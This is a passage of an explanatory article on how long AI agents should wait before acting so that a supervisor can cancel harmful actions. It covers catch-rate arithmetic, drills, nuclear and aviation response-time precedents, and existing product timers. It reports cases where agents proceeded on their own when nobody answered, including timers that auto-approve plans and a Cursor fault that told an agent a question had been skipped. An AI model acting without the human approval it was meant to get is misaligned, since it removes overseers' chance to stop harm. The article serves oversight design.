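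A company without a target can compare the expected harm that one more second of delay prevents with the cost of waiting that second. Suppose that 1% of the delayed actions are harmful and that each harmful action costs $50,000 if it goes ahead. In the example, lengthening the delay from 207 to 208 seconds prevents about 10 cents of expected harm per action. By 450 seconds, another second prevents only about 1 cent. If a second of waiting costs the company 1 cent, it should choose a delay of about 450 seconds, or seven and a half minutes.

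### When the three numbers depend on each other

The formula is exact if d describes only the occasions when the supervisor was available, and F describes only the occasions when she also recognised the problem. A company that measures each number separately and multiplies the averages assumes that the numbers are independent.

Suppose that on quiet days the manager is available for 90% of notices and recognises 80% of the harmful ones. On busy days the figures are 50% and 40%. The averages are still 70% and 60%, but the ceiling is 72% on quiet days and 20% on busy ones. If harmful actions are equally common on both, the overall ceiling is 46%, slightly higher than the 42% the formula gives. If three quarters of them come on busy days, perhaps because the agent has more to do, the ceiling is 33%.

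Timing the manager only on obvious mistakes causes a different error. Suppose half of the harmful actions are obvious, and the manager recognises 90% of them, with a median response time of 20 seconds. She recognises only 30% of the others, with a median of 80 seconds, so her overall recognition rate is still 60%. If the company times her only on the obvious ones, the formula predicts that a 30-second delay will catch 28% of harmful actions, when it will actually catch 22%.

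The length of the window also affects how well people judge and how long they take, so the company should measure all three numbers with a window about as long as the one it plans to use.

### Combining the stages

If a company has separate times for noticing, understanding and cancelling, adding up the 95th percentiles of these stages usually gives a longer delay than is needed to cover 95% of complete responses.

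Suppose that each of the three stages takes 10 seconds on average and that their times are independent and exponentially distributed. The 95th percentile is then 30 seconds for each stage and 63 seconds for the total. Adding the three stages' 95th percentiles gives 90 seconds, which overestimates the 95th percentile of the total because somebody who is slow to notice is usually not slow at both of the other stages. All three stages exceed 30 seconds in only 1 response in 8,000, and a 90-second window would include 99.4% of responses.

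Adding the percentiles gives the right answer if the slow responses at each stage always coincide, as they might if the manager is slow at every stage when she is tired. Otherwise, it can give a delay that is far too short. Suppose that for 4% of alerts her phone is in another room, which delays her noticing by ten minutes. Independently, for 4% of alerts the app has logged her out and she can't get back in for ten minutes. Without these problems, noticing and cancelling take at most 10 seconds each. Both 95th percentiles are then at most 10 seconds, because each problem affects fewer than 5% of alerts, and their sum is at most 20 seconds. But at least one of the problems affects 7.8% of responses, so the 95th percentile of the total time is over ten minutes.

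Averages do add up, but percentiles generally don't. The easiest solution is to time the whole response. If the company has only the separate stages, or wants to know what would happen if it changed one of them, it can simulate the total:

1. Pick one recorded time at random for each stage.
2. Add them up.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the totals.
4. Read off the 9,500th, which estimates the 95th percentile.

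If the company recorded the times for several stages during the same response, it should sample those times together to preserve any tendency to be slow at all of them. The simulation can also draw at random whether the manager is available and whether she recognises the problem, and count the action as missed unless both are true. The catch rate is the share of runs that end in a cancellation before W.

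Simulating 10,000 responses from 30 real ones adds no new evidence about how long people take to respond. For example, if a dead phone battery didn't delay any of the 30 real responses, the simulation won't account for that kind of delay.

### Time margins in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. When something goes wrong in a reactor, physics determines how long the operators have to respond, and the engineers must show that people can act within that time. A company that delays an AI agent's action chooses how long people have, but it also needs to estimate how long they take.

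*Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2007, sets out one approach for nuclear plants where operators must go and work equipment by hand during a fire. It defines the time available as the period from the first cue until harm occurs. The time required consists of diagnosis time, in which operators work out what is needed and decide to do it, and implementation time, in which they fetch tools, travel, act and check the result.

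An action is *feasible* if a crew can do it in the time available, even if they succeed in only one attempt out of three. It is *reliable* if different crews can do it repeatedly under varying conditions. If a company has seen its office manager cancel one email in time, it has shown that cancelling is feasible but not that it is reliable.

Plants use a timed demonstration to test whether an action is feasible. For the action to be reliable, they need extra time for whatever the demonstration leaves out, such as smoke, a locked door, a slower crew or a mistake that has to be corrected. In 2004 a panel of six experts tried to decide how much extra time to add. In one scenario, two operators protect a cooling system by pulling electrical breakers and closing a valve. This was assumed to take 24 minutes in a demonstration. Working step by step, the experts estimated that it would take between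 28 and 46 minutes in a real fire. They disagreed most about closing the valve, which took 4 minutes in the demonstration. Their estimates for that step ranged from 5 to 14 minutes.

The panel settled on a time margin of at least a factor of 2, so a plant would need to have at least twice as much time available as the demonstration took. The panel based this factor on informed judgement, not on measurements of crews in fires. NRC staff published the panel's reasoning as an illustration and cautioned that the factor isn't a rule.

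Setting the delay at twice the median response time would be a poor rule for an office agent. The more a person's response times vary, the larger the multiple has to be. A delay of k times the median includes a fraction Φ(ln k/s) of the successful responses, where s measures how much the response times vary. The manager's s is 1, so doubling the median to 80 seconds includes only 76% of them, and including 95% takes a factor of 5.2. Doubling would include 95% if s were about 0.42, which is plausible for a trained crew on duty.

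### Forty-five seconds per switch

An industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, was meant to give engineers fixed numbers. *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* (Beare, Crowe and colleagues, 1982) describes an early draft. The designer first subtracts the time that the alarm and the equipment need from the time available. The remaining time must include a period for the operators to recover from the initial shock, diagnose the problem and plan. This period is longer for events that are more severe, rarer or less familiar. The designer then allows at least 45 seconds for each separate manipulation, such as turning a switch and checking that it worked. If there isn't enough time for all of this, the plant has to automate the action.

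Beare and colleagues tested the draft with 24 groups of operators in a control-room simulator. Most responses fell within the allowed times. The draft's margins were based on the severity of the event, but operators weren't systematically slower in more severe events. Operators also left out required steps more than 5% of the time, and the draft didn't cover incorrect performance. They often acted on a symptom before diagnosing its cause, and used the plant's reaction to work out what was wrong.

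The technical basis for the numbers also wasn't publicly available to review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) says the committee advised the NRC in 1995 not to rely on the standard for this reason. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and keep track of required times.

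The order of the calculation applies to an agent too, although the 45 seconds has little to do with tapping "cancel" on a phone. The company should subtract the time for the alert to arrive and the block to take effect before it asks whether the manager has long enough. Another of the standard's conditions also applies. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) quotes it as allowing a plant to leave an action to an operator only if a single mistake in one manipulation wouldn't cause the plant to exceed its safety limits. By that test, an agent that can wipe a company's only copy of its accounts needs a better safeguard than one person with a cancel button.

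The same notice describes a plant that assumed a response time without enough evidence. Salem Unit 2, a reactor in New Jersey, changed its procedure for keeping the core cooled after a small leak. The procedure involved more than ten manual actions, and the operating company assumed that 11.3 minutes would be enough. The NRC objected that the evidence didn't cover the hardest case, in which a particular valve fails to close automatically. The plant's simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, so the crews who tested the new timing had never faced it. The analysis also left out mistakes the operators might make.

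### Curves of time against reliability

A *time-reliability curve* gives the chance that people still haven't responded after a given time, and can be used instead of a single margin. The best-known one, from Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the chance that a control-room team has failed to diagnose one abnormal event by a given time.

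| Time since the signal | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| about a day | 1 in 100,000 |

Swain and Guttmann relied mostly on expert judgement and warned that the true values could be ten or more times higher or lower. The curve also overstates how much extra time helps. At Three Mile Island, the operators settled on wrong explanations, and more than two hours passed before anyone shut off the leak from a relief valve that had stuck open, though one accident can't disprove a probability.

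The Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model, which G. W. Hannaman and colleagues developed in 1984, scales the curve to the task. The chance that a crew hasn't responded by time t is

P(t) = exp(−[(t/T½ − C_γ)/C_η]^β)

- T½ is the crew's median response time, which the analyst adjusts for experience, stress and the quality of the controls.
- C_γ is the shortest possible response, as a fraction of T½.
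- C_η sets how far the times spread out beyond that minimum.
- β sets the shape of the curve.

The last three parameters take fixed values that depend on the type of behaviour. *Skill-based* behaviour is nearly automatic, *rule-based* behaviour follows a known procedure, and *knowledge-based* behaviour means working out an unfamiliar problem. The table shows the chance of no response within an 80-second window when the median response time is 40 seconds.

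| Behaviour | C_γ | C_η | β | No response after 80 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.2 | 1.8% |
| Rule-based | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.9 | 12% |
| Knowledge-based | 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.8 | 19% |

For the same median and window, the analyst's choice of behaviour type changes the answer tenfold. Cancelling an email to an unknown address could be rule-based or knowledge-based, depending on whether the manager has a rule for it and remembers the rule at the time. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) checked the formula against timings from a full-scale simulator. The basic framework agreed with the data, but the results were very sensitive to the choice of behaviour type, and the comparison raised doubts about the methods for estimating the median.

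The formula is least believable for long windows. On the skill-based curve, the chance of no response after 207 seconds is about 1 in 50 million. Nobody has observed enough operators to support that figure, and it is far more likely that something like a fire alarm or a dropped phone would prevent a response.

Researchers then timed many more crews in simulators, and the resulting method, HCR/ORE (for "operator reliability experiments"), dropped the three types of behaviour. It uses a lognormal curve whose spread comes from the simulator data. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* sets out the times that go into it. T_SW is the whole time until the undesired outcome, T_delay the time until the cue arrives, and t_m the time needed to carry out the action. With T½ now covering only the median time to diagnose and decide, and σ the standard deviation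 of the logarithms, the chance of being too late is

P = 1 − Φ(ln((T_SW − T_delay − t_m)/T½)/σ)

This calculation is the same as the one for F(W), except that it subtracts the fixed delays first. If the delay is 45 seconds, the alert takes 2 seconds to arrive, and the manager needs 4 seconds to tap "cancel" and have the server block the email, she has 39 seconds to notice the alert, understand it and decide. If her median time for those three steps is 20 seconds and σ is 1, a quarter of her cancellations come too late.

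More recent methods also separate running out of time from failures that more time wouldn't prevent, such as misreading an instrument. In IDHEAS-ECA, which the NRC developed in the 2020s, an action succeeds with probability (1 − P_t) × (1 − P_c), where P_t is the chance that time runs out and P_c is the chance that people get it wrong even with enough time. The two factors being multiplied correspond to F and d in the catch-rate formula. A control room doesn't need a separate factor for availability, because somebody is always on shift, but leaving it out for an office agent would be a serious mistake.

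### Four seconds in the cockpit

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS did this repeatedly, and the pilots had to counteract it each time or cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

Before the 737 MAX entered service, Boeing had to classify the danger of an unintended activation. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the company assumed that pilots would treat the activation like a runaway stabiliser, a known fault, and respond within four seconds. US aviation guidance used the same response time for runaway stabilisers. An international panel of regulators later looked for studies supporting the guidance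 on reaction times and found none.

In November 2012 a Boeing engineer reported on simulator tests in which one test pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the condition "catastrophic", a term that normally implies the loss of the aircraft. The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots wouldn't recognise the problem quickly enough.

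Between 2015 and 2018, six internal Boeing documents described four seconds as a typical reaction time and a reaction time of more than ten seconds as catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. The 737 MAX's former chief engineer said he learned of the ten-second result only while preparing for his interview with the committee in 2020.

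Four seconds was therefore an estimate of a typical response time, but Boeing relied on it as if nearly every pilot would respond that fast. Two pilots are far too few to estimate a percentile, but the test was still a warning, because if only 5% of pilots needed more than four seconds, a test of two would include one of them less than 10% of the time.

The tests were also easier than the real emergency. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, explains that Boeing simulated the hazard by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots had to pick out one problem from several, and the alerts pointed towards different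 checklists.

The NTSB compared three flights on which this happened, and the crews responded in three different ways:

- On the flight before the first crash, in the same aircraft, the captain cut the power to the motor, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely.
- The next crew corrected the nose-down movements more than 20 times in about six minutes, but didn't fully counter the last few.
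- The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently cut the power after the second activation, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. The flight data suggest that the power was back on shortly before the crash.

Slow reactions were only part of the problem in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The pilots countered MCAS within seconds, but the emergency continued. A single assumed response time didn't account for whether they would identify the right procedure, or whether it would still work by the time they used it.

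A test of an agent's supervisor can be unrealistic in the same way. If the agent has misunderstood its task, it may announce twelve actions at once while colleagues call to ask why their files have moved. A drill with a single notice and no interruptions would show little about how quickly the supervisor could find the action to cancel. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop proper methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond, including when several alerts sound together.

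### Measuring the numbers with drills

A company can estimate all three numbers in the catch-rate formula by planting errors. Unlike practice at stopping the agent, these drills should be unannounced, because a manager who expects one is already available and suspicious. Random times are best, including lunch and the last ten minutes of the day. In its guidance on demonstrations, the NRC similarly calls for a randomly selected crew, and its expert panel warned plants against picking the most recently trained crew and letting it prepare. The panel also wanted people to start from as far away as they might reasonably be.

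For each drill, the system should log every step from the announcement to the block, including when somebody opened the notice. Suppose that a company runs 100 drills with a ten-minute window, with these results:

- Nobody opened the notice in 30 of them.
- In 28, the manager read the notice and let the action through.
- In 42, she cancelled it.

Availability is then about 70%, and recognition is 42 out of 70, or 60%. Only the 42 cancellations provide times for F. An unopened notice may also mean that she was at her desk and ignored it, so the company should ask her afterwards. A louder alert might get her attention if she is at her desk, but it won't reach her if she is out.

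### People who never respond

A shorter window makes some of the missing responses harder to interpret. If the manager is still reading when a two-minute window closes, the company knows only that she needed more than two minutes. Statisticians call such a time *censored*. Leaving it out or recording it as exactly two minutes makes people look faster than they are.

If every drill has the same window, the company can count unfinished responses as longer than the window and read off only the percentiles that fall inside it. For example, if 17 of 20 responses finish within a two-minute window, the 17th fastest marks the 85th percentile. The 95th percentile is longer than two minutes, but the company can't tell from the drills how much longer.

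If the drills' windows differ in length, the *Kaplan–Meier* method counts each drill for as long as it lasted. Suppose that a supervisor is present and recognises the problem in ten drills, five with a one-minute window and five with a five-minute window. Four responses finish in the first minute, leaving 60% unfinished. Three of the six unfinished drills end then because their windows close. One of the other three finishes by the fifth minute, leaving two thirds of that group unfinished. The estimated share unfinished after five minutes is therefore 0.6 × 2/3 = 40%, so an estimated 60% would finish within five minutes.

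Counting the closed windows as failures would give 50%, and leaving them out would give 71%. The method assumes that people whose windows closed early would have responded like the rest if given more time. That is doubtful if having only a minute made them hurry, which is a good reason to use the same window throughout.

If the manager read the notice and decided that the action was fine, her response isn't censored. The company should count that drill as a failure when it estimates d and leave it out when it estimates F.

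### How many drills it takes

The slowest of n response times is longer than the true 95th percentile with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This probability is at least 95% when n is 59 or more. For the 99th percentile, n must be at least 299. A company with 59 successful responses can therefore use the slowest response time as a cautious delay, although a single very slow response could make the delay far longer than necessary.

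Only 42% of the drills in the example produce a successful response, so it takes about 140 drills to get the 59 responses needed for the 95th percentile and about 710 to get the 299 needed for the 99th. At one drill a week, that is nearly three years for the 95th percentile and almost 14 for the 99th. More frequent drills would take less time overall, but they would also make the manager more suspicious than she is in normal work.

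An estimate that is neither too high nor too low takes even more data. With 200 successful responses, a company whose true 95th percentile is 207 seconds would typically get an estimate between about 160 and 310 seconds. Fitting a lognormal curve gives similar precision with about 60 responses, because the faster responses then help to estimate how long the slow ones take. But this depends on the curve having the right shape for slow responses, where the company has the fewest measurements to check it. The calculations also treat the responses as independent, so 60 drills with one manager reveal little about how quickly her replacement would respond.

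The company in the example doesn't need to know its 95th percentile precisely. A delay of 144 seconds, its 90th percentile, would catch 38% of harmful actions, compared with 40% for a delay of 207 seconds, its 95th. The company would gain more by finding out why its manager read 28 notices about harmful actions and let the actions through. The highest percentiles matter only when somebody is nearly always there and nearly always recognises the problem, because then most of the remaining misses are responses that came too late.

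## Delays in use and what has been measured about them

Several research prototypes and commercial products use countdowns like the office agent's. Their makers rarely explain the length they chose and hardly ever publish how often people cancel. But we can roughly tell from the length alone which stages of a response a person could finish in time.

### Five seconds per step

CowPilot is a browser extension from Carnegie Mellon University that lets a person and an AI agent share a task on a website. The agent proposes one step at a time, highlights the button or text box it is about to use, and explains why. The extension waits at most five seconds, then carries out the step unless the user objects. A user who objects can do a few steps by hand and then press "resume" to hand the task back.

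*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) gives no reason for choosing a five-second delay. Three of its authors acted as users to test the extension on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of practice websites. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the agent completed 48% of the tasks alone, the people completed 89% alone, and together they completed 95%. The users stepped in 0.73 times per task, or about once for every nine steps the agent took, usually because the agent was stuck or had made an obvious mistake, such as clicking "Customers" when it was looking for an order.

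The rise from 48% to 95% looks like strong support for a five-second window. But the trial also added a person who could do most of the tasks unaided. Suppose that CowPilot had no cancellation window at all, and that the user let the agent finish and then redid every failed task by hand, succeeding 89% of the time. The success rate would be

0.48 + 0.52 × 0.89 = 94%

That is almost the same as the 95% in the trial. The calculation assumes that the user can tell which tasks failed, that those tasks are no harder for a person than the rest, and that the agent's mistakes do no lasting damage. The last assumption is reasonable on a practice website, but not when the agent is emailing a customer list.

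The trial also used only one length of delay, so it can't show whether three seconds or ten would have worked better. The users had helped to build the system, and Ou and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the tasks may have affected the results. They measured how many tasks succeeded, but not how many harmful steps the users stopped or how often they objected too late.

When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with a much weaker model, Llama 8B, the agent completed 4% of the tasks alone and 81% with a person, which was 8 percentage points lower than people achieved without the agent. Being able to correct an agent therefore doesn't guarantee a better result than doing the work by hand.

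A five-second delay is plausible for CowPilot because the user is already watching and can recognise a wrong click at a glance. In the driving studies, most people who were watching responded in about that time. A user can read about 20 words in five seconds, so a longer explanation would use up the whole delay. A much longer pause would be tiresome, because the agent takes about six steps per task and already spends up to half a minute waiting.

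### Twenty users, some of whom hardly ever objected

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, gave CowPilot to 20 people. Each person did ten set tasks and ten of their own choice, and the 400 task records make up CowCorpus. The agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6 on the set tasks, compared with 6.1 and 0.9 on the tasks people chose.

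The researchers sorted users into four groups by how often they stepped in, how much they did, how late they did it and whether they handed control back. The "hands-off" group rarely stepped in, and its records contained no interventions usable for training a model, so the researchers left it out of the training.

The hands-off users may have let the agent work without interruption because it made few mistakes on their tasks, or because they had stopped checking. The record would look the same in either case. To calculate a catch rate, someone would have to count the wrong steps that users let through, which Guo and colleagues did not report. Participants could also try each task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the worst failures may be missing.

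The users who stepped in had reasons besides correcting errors. Some didn't know exactly what they wanted until they saw the agent about to do something else. For example, they realised they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when the agent went to buy some. The delay lets users act on preferences they hadn't thought of when they gave the agent its instructions.

The drawback was that users had to watch constantly in case the next step was wrong. They gave an average rating of 4.05 out of 7 when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone. If every step on a set task waited the full five seconds, the pauses took up about 36 of the agent's 93 seconds on the task.

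Guo and colleagues then built a version called PlowPilot, which interrupts the user only at steps where a model predicts they would want to step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the original. But in a test on 251 recorded steps, the researchers' two general models each predicted only 8 of the 37 steps at which users had stepped in. The better model was right about 85.3% of the steps, the same share as a rule that always predicted the user would not step in.

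Users evidently liked having fewer interruptions. The ratings don't show whether people caught as many mistakes, and a user who relaxes between interruptions could easily catch fewer. A company that delays only some of its agent's actions would do better to choose them by how much harm they could do than by how likely somebody is to object.

### Thirty seconds to read a plan

Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, can show the user a plan before it changes any code. According to Cognition's undated guide *Interactive Planning*, Devin waits 30 seconds for feedback by default and then goes ahead. Users can change the wait in the settings. For complex tasks, Cognition recommends clicking "Wait for my approval", which turns the countdown into an approval prompt. Cognition doesn't explain why it chose 30 seconds or report how many people respond in time.

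A person reading at average speed can read about 119 words in 30 seconds, or about 65 when reading slowly enough to find something out of place. Devin's plans often include code and links to the files it comes from. Few people could check such a plan in 30 seconds.

But before the countdown ends, the user only has to notice the plan and click the button to make Devin wait, which takes far less time than judging the plan. The office manager in the first example noticed the agent's message after 11 seconds. If she could have paused the countdown then, she would have had as long as she liked to find out who Jo Marsh was.

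A pause button only helps a user who sees the plan. Devin searches the code before it writes anything, and the user may well have turned to other work by the time the plan appears. In the study of phone messages, people looked at only a quarter of the messages in less than a minute, so a 30-second window would probably end before most users who had turned to other work saw the plan.

Google's coding agent, Jules, also shows a plan and asks the user to approve it. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, another undated guide, says that if the user navigates away, a timer will eventually approve the plan. It doesn't say how long the timer runs. It says the timer is for convenience, so that users don't have to "babysit" the agent.

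Jules's rule is the reverse of OpenAI's watch mode, which paused the agent when the user left. It would be a bad rule for sending emails, but it is more defensible for a plan to change code, because a programmer can usually throw the changes away and a bad plan mainly wastes work.

In January 2026, Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) announced a further check, a second agent that reviews and improves any plan that doesn't need a person's approval. Google reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. A failed task isn't necessarily harmful, and the announcement doesn't compare the second agent with a human reviewer. But the second agent reads the plan even when the user is asleep, whereas a timer can run out without anyone reading it.

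### Agents that stop waiting for an answer

Coding agents also ask questions during a job, such as which of two designs the user prefers. In 2026 Anthropic added a 60-second timer to these questions in Claude Code. If nobody answered, the agent made its own choice and carried on.

Thariq, the developer who made the change, explained on the forum Hacker News that questions had started to block long jobs unexpectedly. One user described leaving a job that should have run for hours and returning to find that the agent had stopped early on to ask a question. The timer fixed that problem, but it was added because the agent was losing time, not because of how long people need to answer. Thariq mentioned good feedback from inside the company but gave no figures.

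According to nocode.tech, the timer didn't apply to permission prompts or plan approvals. But some users had turned permission prompts off, so a question was their last chance to stop a mistake. If someone answered part of a question and then stepped away, the timer submitted the unfinished answer and the model guessed the rest. Thariq wrote that he hadn't really meant the questions to be a safety check, but some users had come to treat them as one.

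After complaints, Anthropic changed the program so that questions no longer time out by default. According to Anthropic's list of settings, users can choose a limit of 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes, after which the agent continues with whatever options they had already selected.

A minute is enough for a user who is looking at the screen and understands the question. Ten minutes is also enough for many people who have gone to make coffee. If someone starts a job at bedtime, the agent will go on without an answer under all three settings, and the length of the delay affects only how long it waits first.

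Other tools have similar timers. Gamecraft's agent waits 60 seconds by default before choosing the first of its own suggested answers, and users can set the wait from 1 to 300 seconds. They can see the countdown and override it by clicking another suggestion or typing an answer. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a countdown for new questions in a test version of OpenAI's Codex. The countdown disappears when the user opens the answer box or types in it.

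It is sensible for any cancellation window to pause its countdown once a supervisor starts to respond. Her response shows that she is there, and a running countdown would only make her hurry. The pause needs its own time limit in case she walks away again, and the system should keep holding the action when that limit runs out.

A fault in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows what can happen without such a rule. In *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* (2026), a user on Cursor's forum reported that unanswered questions sometimes closed by themselves, and the agent then received a message that the user had skipped them. In eight tests, the questions closed after between 18 minutes and more than three hours. On another occasion, one closed after only 44 seconds. Once, a question closed while the user was typing an answer.

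Cursor's staff confirmed the fault. The connection dropped when it sat idle for too long, and the program treated the missing answer as a skip. An early fix was incomplete, and a user of version 3.7.40 reported in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that questions still timed out. The staff say that in version 3.10 and later, the agent keeps waiting.

Nobody had chosen this delay, and the agent couldn't tell that the person hadn't answered. A system that enforces a delay should therefore record "no answer" separately from "the supervisor saw this and allowed it". Otherwise the company can't apply a different expiry rule when nobody is there, and its records will overstate how much its people have reviewed.

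re:cinq documents a tool that runs agents through a series of stages, with an example that uses a longer timer. In the example, a person reviews a plan before the agents carry it out, and if nobody responds within an hour, the tool approves the plan. An hour covers a meeting or a lunch break, but a one-hour window that opens at a random time has a 73% chance of falling entirely outside the office manager's working hours. The example also has an "abort" option with the key "q". Changing the default from "a" (approve) to "q" should be enough to make the tool stop the job when nobody responds.

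### Undo Send and a countdown on Facebook

*Time-Delayed Execution*, a page from AI Design Patterns, recommends a visible countdown of 5 seconds, 30 seconds or several minutes before an agent's high-impact actions. It gives no measurements to support those lengths. It names Gmail's Undo Send as one of the features that made the idea popular.

Google introduced Undo Send in Gmail in 2009 as an experiment with a five-second delay. Users can now choose a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Gmail holds each email for that long, then sends it unless the user clicks "Undo". The feature is meant for mistakes people notice just after they press "Send", such as a forgotten attachment. There seem to be no public figures on how often people use it.

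Gmail's Undo Send is a poor guide to how long an agent should wait. People who use it have just written the email and are still looking at the screen, so they don't have to notice an alert or work out what the email is. Those stages took 22 of the office manager's 27 seconds. Deciding and cancelling took the other 5, which is Gmail's shortest setting. A delay of 5, 10 or 20 seconds would have been too short for her to cancel an agent's email.

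In *A Field Trial of Privacy Nudges for Facebook* (2014), Wang and colleagues tested software that made two changes to Facebook's web page for 28 users over six weeks. One change was a 10-second countdown before a post appeared, during which the user could cancel it, edit it or publish it immediately. The other reminded users who would be able to see the post.

People found the countdown both helpful and annoying. Reminding them of their audience could prevent unintended disclosures without burdening them much. This fits the evidence on announcements, where a line such as "No earlier emails to this address" may help more than a longer delay.

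The trial is a better test of whether people will tolerate a delay than of how long it should be. All of the countdowns lasted 10 seconds, and in six weeks 28 people are unlikely to write many posts they would badly regret. A button for publishing immediately also lets impatient users, who may well need the delay most, skip it. The office agent shouldn't have such a button, though its supervisor could.

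### Holding a payment

Banks use much longer delays, partly because the customer may need time to realise that something is wrong. Banks in the United Kingdom must normally complete a payment by the end of the next business day, but since October 2024 they have been able to hold it for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has defrauded the customer. They can use the extra time to investigate and contact the customer, and must then make the payment or refuse it.

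The bank, not the customer, monitors payments at first. Its software and staff pick out a small number of suspicious payments to hold. Fraud is far more common among these than among payments in general, so each one is worth a phone call.

Extra time can also help bank customers recognize a fraudulent payment, whereas it rarely improved recognition in the experiments on approving commands. Fraudsters often rush their victims and tell them what to say to the bank. After a day without that pressure, or a conversation with a relative, a customer may see the payment differently. A longer hold therefore raises d as well as F in the catch-rate formula. More time alone doesn't help an office manager who has misread a notice, because she has no reason to look at it again unless the system or a colleague prompts her.

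Singapore's banks use a delay to protect customers when a thief takes over their accounts. Since 2022 they have waited at least 12 hours before activating a new digital token, the software key that authorises payments. They also notify the customer, who can object if the request came from a thief.

A 12-hour delay is useful because it is longer than a night's sleep, though the banks may have chosen it for other reasons. A customer who sleeps for eight hours still has at least four waking hours to see the message. A thief could easily have got around a 30-minute delay by making the request at 2 a.m.

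### Two days for outsiders to object or leave

Some financial services run as programs on a *blockchain*, a public record that many computers maintain together. People who hold a service's tokens vote on changes to its program. A *governance timelock* then delays each approved change for a fixed time, during which anyone can inspect it.

Compound, a lending service, uses a timelock to delay changes by at least two days. Timelocks are usually meant to give people who dislike a change enough time to notice it, understand it and withdraw their money before it takes effect. Two days is a judgement about how long that takes. The service relies on its users, programmers and security researchers to watch for changes, but none of them has a duty to do so.

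In September 2021 Compound's token holders approved a change with a mistake in its code. Nobody stopped the change during the vote or the timelock, and the program then began distributing tokens worth tens of millions of dollars to people who weren't entitled to them. Compound's developers knew what was wrong almost at once, but every correction had to go through the same vote and timelock, which took about a week.

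An agent's delay needs exceptions for the same reason. If the agent has shared a folder with a stranger, the manager must be able to revoke the stranger's access without waiting through another delay.

Beanstalk, another blockchain service, lost about $182 million in April 2022. Its rules let a two-thirds majority pass an emergency proposal after one day. An attacker submitted a harmful proposal, waited a day, borrowed enough money to control the vote for a few seconds, and approved it. The proposal was public the whole time, but nobody stopped it. The one-day delay was far longer than any of the countdowns in AI agents, but it did little to protect Beanstalk because no particular person had the job of checking proposals.

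### Seven days to prove a result wrong

An *optimistic rollup* processes transactions off the main Ethereum blockchain to save money, then reports the results to it. Ethereum accepts each result unless somebody proves it wrong during a *challenge period*, typically about seven days. People moving their money back to the main blockchain have to wait until the period ends.

The watchers run software that repeats the calculations and compares the answers in far less than a week. Developers usually justify the seven days by the danger that an attacker could keep a challenge from reaching the blockchain, in which case people would need time to notice the attack and organise a response. Most of the week is therefore an allowance for stop latency. Seven days is a cautious round number that was not based on measurements of how long people take to respond.

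A rollup needs only one honest watcher to object, but extra watchers add little protection if they share a weakness, such as the same faulty program.

An office agent has few of these advantages. Its emails are private, so outsiders can't check them, and no software can check by calculation whether Jo Marsh should have the customer list. Holding the email for seven days wouldn't give the manager a reason to respond, although she would have plenty of time.

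### What the lengths are based on

None of the lengths below appears to come from measured response times. In the last column, "convention" means that nobody has published a reason for that particular length. "Judgement" means that there is a reason to allow roughly that much time, but no response data supports the exact number.

| Delay | Length | If nobody objects or answers | Who should be watching | Basis for the length |
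|---|---|---|---|---|
| CowPilot's next step | Up to 5 seconds | The step goes ahead | The user, continuously | Convention |
| Devin's plan | 30 seconds, adjustable | Devin proceeds | The user | Convention |
| Jules's plan | Unpublished | The timer approves the plan | A second agent, if the user has left | Unknown |
| Claude Code's questions | No limit by default; 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes by choice | The agent continues | The user | Convention |
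| Gamecraft's questions | 60 seconds, adjustable | The agent takes its first suggestion | The user | Convention |
| re:cinq's example review | 1 hour | The tool approves the plan | A reviewer | Convention |
| Gmail's Undo Send | 5 to 30 seconds | Gmail sends the email | The sender | Convention |
| Facebook countdown | 10 seconds | The post appears | The person posting | Convention, tried on 28 people |
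| New digital token in Singapore | At least 12 hours | The bank activates the token | The customer | Judgement |
| Suspicious payment in the UK | Up to 4 business days | The bank must pay or refuse | The bank, then the customer | Judgement |
| Compound's timelock | At least 2 days | The change takes effect | Users and other outsiders | Judgement |
| Optimistic rollup | About 7 days | Ethereum accepts the result | Anyone running the checking software | Judgement |
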